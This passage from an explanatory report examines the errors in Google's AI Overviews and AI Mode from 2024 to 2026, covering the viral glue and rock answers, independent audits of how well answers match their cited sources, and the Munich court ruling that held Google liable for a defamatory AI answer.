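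In March 2024 Google began showing the answers, which it now called AI overviews, to some Americans who had not signed up. This meant it could no longer defend a bad answer by saying that everyone who saw it had volunteered. Schwartz reported in *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface* that Google wanted feedback from a more general population. The test covered a small share of US searches, and Google chose queries it was highly confident of answering well, such as how to get marks off painted walls. Search Engine Land's *Google AI overviews launch in UK* reported a similar test on a "small slice" of logged-in users in Britain, where SGE had never been available.

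## The same weaknesses in AI Overviews, May 2024 to December 2026

On 14 May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, the successor to SGE, to everyone using its search engine in the United States. Within about ten days, people had posted many screenshots of strange answers on social media. One answer suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day. Readers traced the glue suggestion to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit and the rock advice to *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper.

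Liz Reid, by then the head of Google Search, explained the errors on 30 May in a post called *AI Overviews: About last week*. Before the screenshots spread, almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and almost no website discussed the question seriously, so the question was a data void of the kind Google had described in 2023. A geological software company had republished the *Onion* article, and the AI Overview linked to that copy. Reid blamed the glue answer on sarcastic posts in discussion forums. She also said many of the screenshots were fake.

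According to Reid, Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, cut back on satire, and limited the use of posts by ordinary users in answers where they could mislead. It also restricted when AI Overviews appeared for queries where they had not proved helpful, and refined when they appeared for health queries. Reid reported that AI Overviews had broken Google's content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries. Outsiders could not check this figure, and it does not measure how often the answers were wrong, because a wrong answer does not necessarily break a content policy.

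Like SGE's answer on fascism, which came from a Nigerian school lesson, the rock and glue answers presented a page's content as fact or advice without regard to the page's purpose. But the 2024 answers came from jokes, whereas the slavery list probably came from reputable pages, so a filter for satire and forum posts would not have changed it. The 2024 errors were also easier to spot, since few people would follow advice to put glue on a pizza, while the proslavery claim could pass for a serious opinion.

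Another answer from the same month was closer to those of 2023. When asked how many Muslim presidents the United States had had, an AI Overview said one, Barack Obama. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that it cited a chapter in an academic book, which discussed the false theory about Obama's religion without endorsing it. The AI Overview had used a good source but presented a claim discussed there as fact. Google removed the answer.

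### Opposite questions, opposite answers

In March 2025 Google introduced AI Mode, a fuller AI search that breaks a question into several related searches and combines the results. It began as an opt-in experiment, and Google opened it to all American users two months later. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes the safeguards for both products and lists AI Mode's known limitations.

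One of these limitations is that AI Mode may give different answers to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" Google had used almost the same example, about reptiles, to describe the problem in featured snippets in 2018, several generations of language models earlier. In 2025 it explained that the same thing can happen in ordinary search, because its systems try to give results relevant to what the person is looking for.

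That explanation is reasonable when someone asks why iguanas make good pets, because they probably do want the advantages and can ask about the drawbacks next. It is less convincing when the searcher doesn't realise the question is slanted, or has picked up the wording from people who want to spread a false belief.

Google also warned that AI Mode, in trying to be neutral and comprehensive, may "equate or liken two topics or concepts that are not equivalent". SGE had done something like this when it weighed democracy against fascism. Google's third warning was that if most web pages on a topic take one view, the answer may reflect the imbalance. The section on AI Overviews contains none of these warnings, but AI Overviews may still have had the same problems, since they too relied on Google's ranking systems and a Gemini language model.

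*Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) reports the results of a January 2026 test of how the wording of a query affects AI Overviews. Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam, researchers at the Australian research centre ADM+S, spent a week collecting the first page of Google results on two subjects. One was chemtrails, the belief that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to modify the weather. The other was 15-minute cities, an urban planning idea that conspiracy theorists regard as a plot to monitor and confine residents. Some queries used ordinary wording, such as "15-minute cities", and others used believers' wording, such as "15 minute city segregation".

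Searches using the believers' wording produced notably different AI Overviews, especially when they referred to lesser-known parts of a theory. Most of these Overviews rejected the theory, but often only by calling it misinformation, without explaining what was wrong with it. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the AI Overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The figure covers only that subject, and the researchers chose the queries, so it is not a rate for conspiracy theories in general.

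It also depends on how they classified the answers. In their published example, the query was "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", and the answer was that critics focus on the control aspect, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". The query was about control, and people who reject the conspiracy theory may still worry about surveillance in smart cities. The answer could therefore be read as a fair summary of a real argument, although someone who already believed the theory might well read it as confirmation.

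AI Overviews did better on chemtrails. Researchers had criticised Google in 2015 for giving the theory prominence, and it responded by demoting some of the results. The newer theory had not received the same attention. This looks similar to 2023, when SGE withheld answers about Hitler but not about the benefits of slavery. It suggests that Google was still better prepared for subjects that had already embarrassed it.

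Google replied that AI Overviews resemble ordinary search, because both look for web pages that fit "the words in your query". It added that the vast majority were accurate and that it uses errors to improve its systems. The comparison with ordinary search is a fair description of the cause, since ordinary results for the believers' queries also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories. But matching words is a weaker defence for an AI Overview than for a list of links, because an AI Overview writes a conclusion and the user may read nothing else.

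### Which searches get no answer

According to Google's March 2025 document, an AI Overview should appear when it adds something to the ordinary results and Google has high confidence in its quality. Google had also refined its systems "with the goal of preventing" AI Overviews on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and they might not appear for breaking news. The company still published no list of topics and no thresholds.

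*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, is the largest independent test of these rules. Its software collected the searches trending in the United States each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, in 19 categories, and entered them into Google using a browser with no history. Of the 55,393 searches, 13.7% brought up an AI Overview. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with a question word and 9.5% for the rest. For queries that began with "how", it was 84.3%.

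AI Overviews appeared for 7.5% of politics queries and 9.6% of law and government queries. Xu and colleagues see these low rates as signs of undisclosed editorial choices. That may be right, but the rate for sport was only 9.8%, and Google is unlikely to consider sports results too sensitive to summarise. Trending searches about politics are often names in the news, which rarely bring up an AI Overview on any subject. The published rates for politics don't account for query wording, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the subject itself.

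Health searches show more clearly that Google did not simply withhold answers on sensitive subjects. AI Overviews appeared for 26.6% of them, nearly twice the average rate, although the sample had only 278 health searches. Google seems to have chosen to answer many health questions under stricter rules about sources, as it said in 2023 that it would.

An earlier Australian study found far more AI Overviews on politics. Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology, analysed more than 17,000 results from April to June 2025. Nearly half of the searches about politics and news brought up an AI Overview, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026), even though Google had indicated that it would limit them for hard news. The two studies used different queries in different countries nearly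 a year apart, so their results do not conflict, but a single rate reveals little about Google's policy.

Weinbrand also found that some searches, mostly about political figures and sensitive political topics, produced the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search." This improved on 2023 only by letting users know that an answer was missing. They still could not tell whether Google had blocked the topic, lacked good sources or had a technical fault. In seven of the St. Louis searches, the same message was in the page's code but hidden from the user.

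Neither study tested several wordings of one sensitive question, as Memon and West had done with abortion. It is therefore still unknown whether a misspelling or synonym could get past Google's blocks as easily in 2026 as in 2023.

### What the cited pages support

Xu and colleagues also checked whether AI Overviews were faithful to their sources. They used a language model to split the answers into 98,020 factual claims and compare each claim with the text of all the pages its answer cited. The model classed 89.0% of the claims as supported. The study counts the other 11.0% as unsupported, because no cited page mentioned them (7.0%), a cited page contradicted them (2.7%), or the cited pages disagreed about them (1.4%). Two people rechecked 100 of the claims, and their agreed judgments matched the model's on 98.

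An unsupported claim may still be true, and the 11.0% rate is probably too high. The software did not read posts on sites such as YouTube and Facebook, so it could not find support there. If all the unsupported claims in answers that cited such sites were supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims counted as supported, mostly because weather forecasts had changed by the time the software read the pages.

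Even the lower figure leaves many errors. The typical AI Overview contained about 12 claims, and only 41.9% of the Overviews had support for every claim. The contradicted claims are the most troubling, because the link beside an answer suggests that the page supports it, and readers can't tell that it doesn't unless they open the page. SGE's answer about the risks of abortion was an error of this kind, and the St. Louis model was instructed to look for such errors by checking that each number belonged to the right subject.

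The results were best in some of the categories where errors matter most. The cited pages supported 94.8% of claims in health and 93.7% in politics, compared with 85.9% in shopping after searches that depended on live information were removed. This is consistent with Google's stricter standard for health and civic topics, but about one health claim in 19 still lacked support.

The pages cited in AI Overviews were fairly good sources. They averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, based on ratings of news sites, against 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. Much of the difference came from ordinary results lower on the page, and the top three were slightly more credible than the AI Overview's sources. Social media and similar sites made up 14% of the citations and half of the ordinary links. Google's 2024 decision to rely less on users' posts may have contributed to their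 lower share of citations, although there is no comparable figure from before the change.

Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and the faithfulness of answers are largely independent, so better sources alone would not solve the problem. They report no direct statistical test of this, and their category figures suggest some connection, since the five categories with the most faithful answers are all among the six with the most credible sources. But the practical conclusion holds, because a model can misread a good page, as the Obama answer had shown.

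The audit could not detect the main fault of the slavery list because it checked claims one at a time and excluded opinions and value judgments. It would have counted "fueling the plantation economy" as supported, and probably also the statement that some people called slavery benevolent, if a cited page quoted them. An answer made up entirely of supported claims can still mislead by omission, so the high score for politics does not guarantee that the answers were balanced.

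### The Munich ruling

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held Google directly responsible for false statements in AI Overviews about a publishing house and its subsidiary. When users typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). The AI Overview for that search began with "Ja" ("Yes") and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It then listed the features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps and frequent name changes, and gave advice on what to do about it.

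The system had confused the publisher with other companies. Its first source was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publisher. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this entity conflation, in which true facts about one subject become a false answer about another. SGE had apparently made a similar error with poisonous mushrooms. In Munich, the wording of the query made matters worse, because the answer confirmed an accusation that Google's own software had suggested.

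The publisher complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and referred the publisher to an online form, then asked for more information on 24 February. A search on 10 February had still produced a similar answer. A later version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. Under German case law, a search engine generally has to act on a linked page only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google added that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. It also pointed to bad online reviews of the publisher.

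The court rejected the comparison with links. The AI Overview had its own wording and structure, and it made statements that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google controlled the algorithms and could compare an answer with its sources, which is much easier than investigating every page on the web. The judges also noted that people can use the internet well without AI Overviews but could hardly use it without search results.

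The court drew on press law to address the links. A newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the headline. An AI Overview is likewise complete in itself, and the judges observed that it would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check all the sources. They were also concerned that a victim might have no remedy if Google were not responsible. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never made the false statements.

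The court issued an interim injunction with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, though it rejected some of the publisher's requests. The original text had already disappeared, but according to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court thought the system might generate something similar again. The St. Louis audit supports this concern. When a search brought up an AI Overview on two different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, so removing one answer, as Google had done in August 2023, gives little assurance about the next.

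Four days later a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark case. A perfume maker had sued because AI Overviews named its products and recommended cheaper "scent twins", with links to the sellers. The court found that users would see the text as a summary of other websites, not as Google's own advertising. Another law firm, Grünecker, prefers this reasoning in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) and warns that treating every AI answer as the provider's statement could encourage companies to withhold too much. But the rulings are compatible, because the Berlin answers stayed close to their sources and the legal question was whether Google had used the trademarks in its own commercial communication.

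Google said in June that it would appeal against the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). There appears to have been no decision on the appeal by early December. Forrester wrote in October that two German courts now treated AI answers as the platform's own speech, so at least one other court may have reached the same conclusion as the Munich court.

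The Munich judgment supports much of Piltch's 2023 argument that a company which writes its own answers is responsible for them, but it does not go as far as he did. The judges relied heavily on the statements that appeared in no source, and they left open whether Google's duty to check an answer begins only once somebody complains. Piltch had also objected to text that SGE copied accurately, such as the lesson on fascism, and the Berlin ruling suggests that Google would have a better defence for such text. The right that the Munich court enforced protects identifiable people and companies from false or unlawful statements about them, so it would not have helped anyone who objected to a list of the benefits of slavery.
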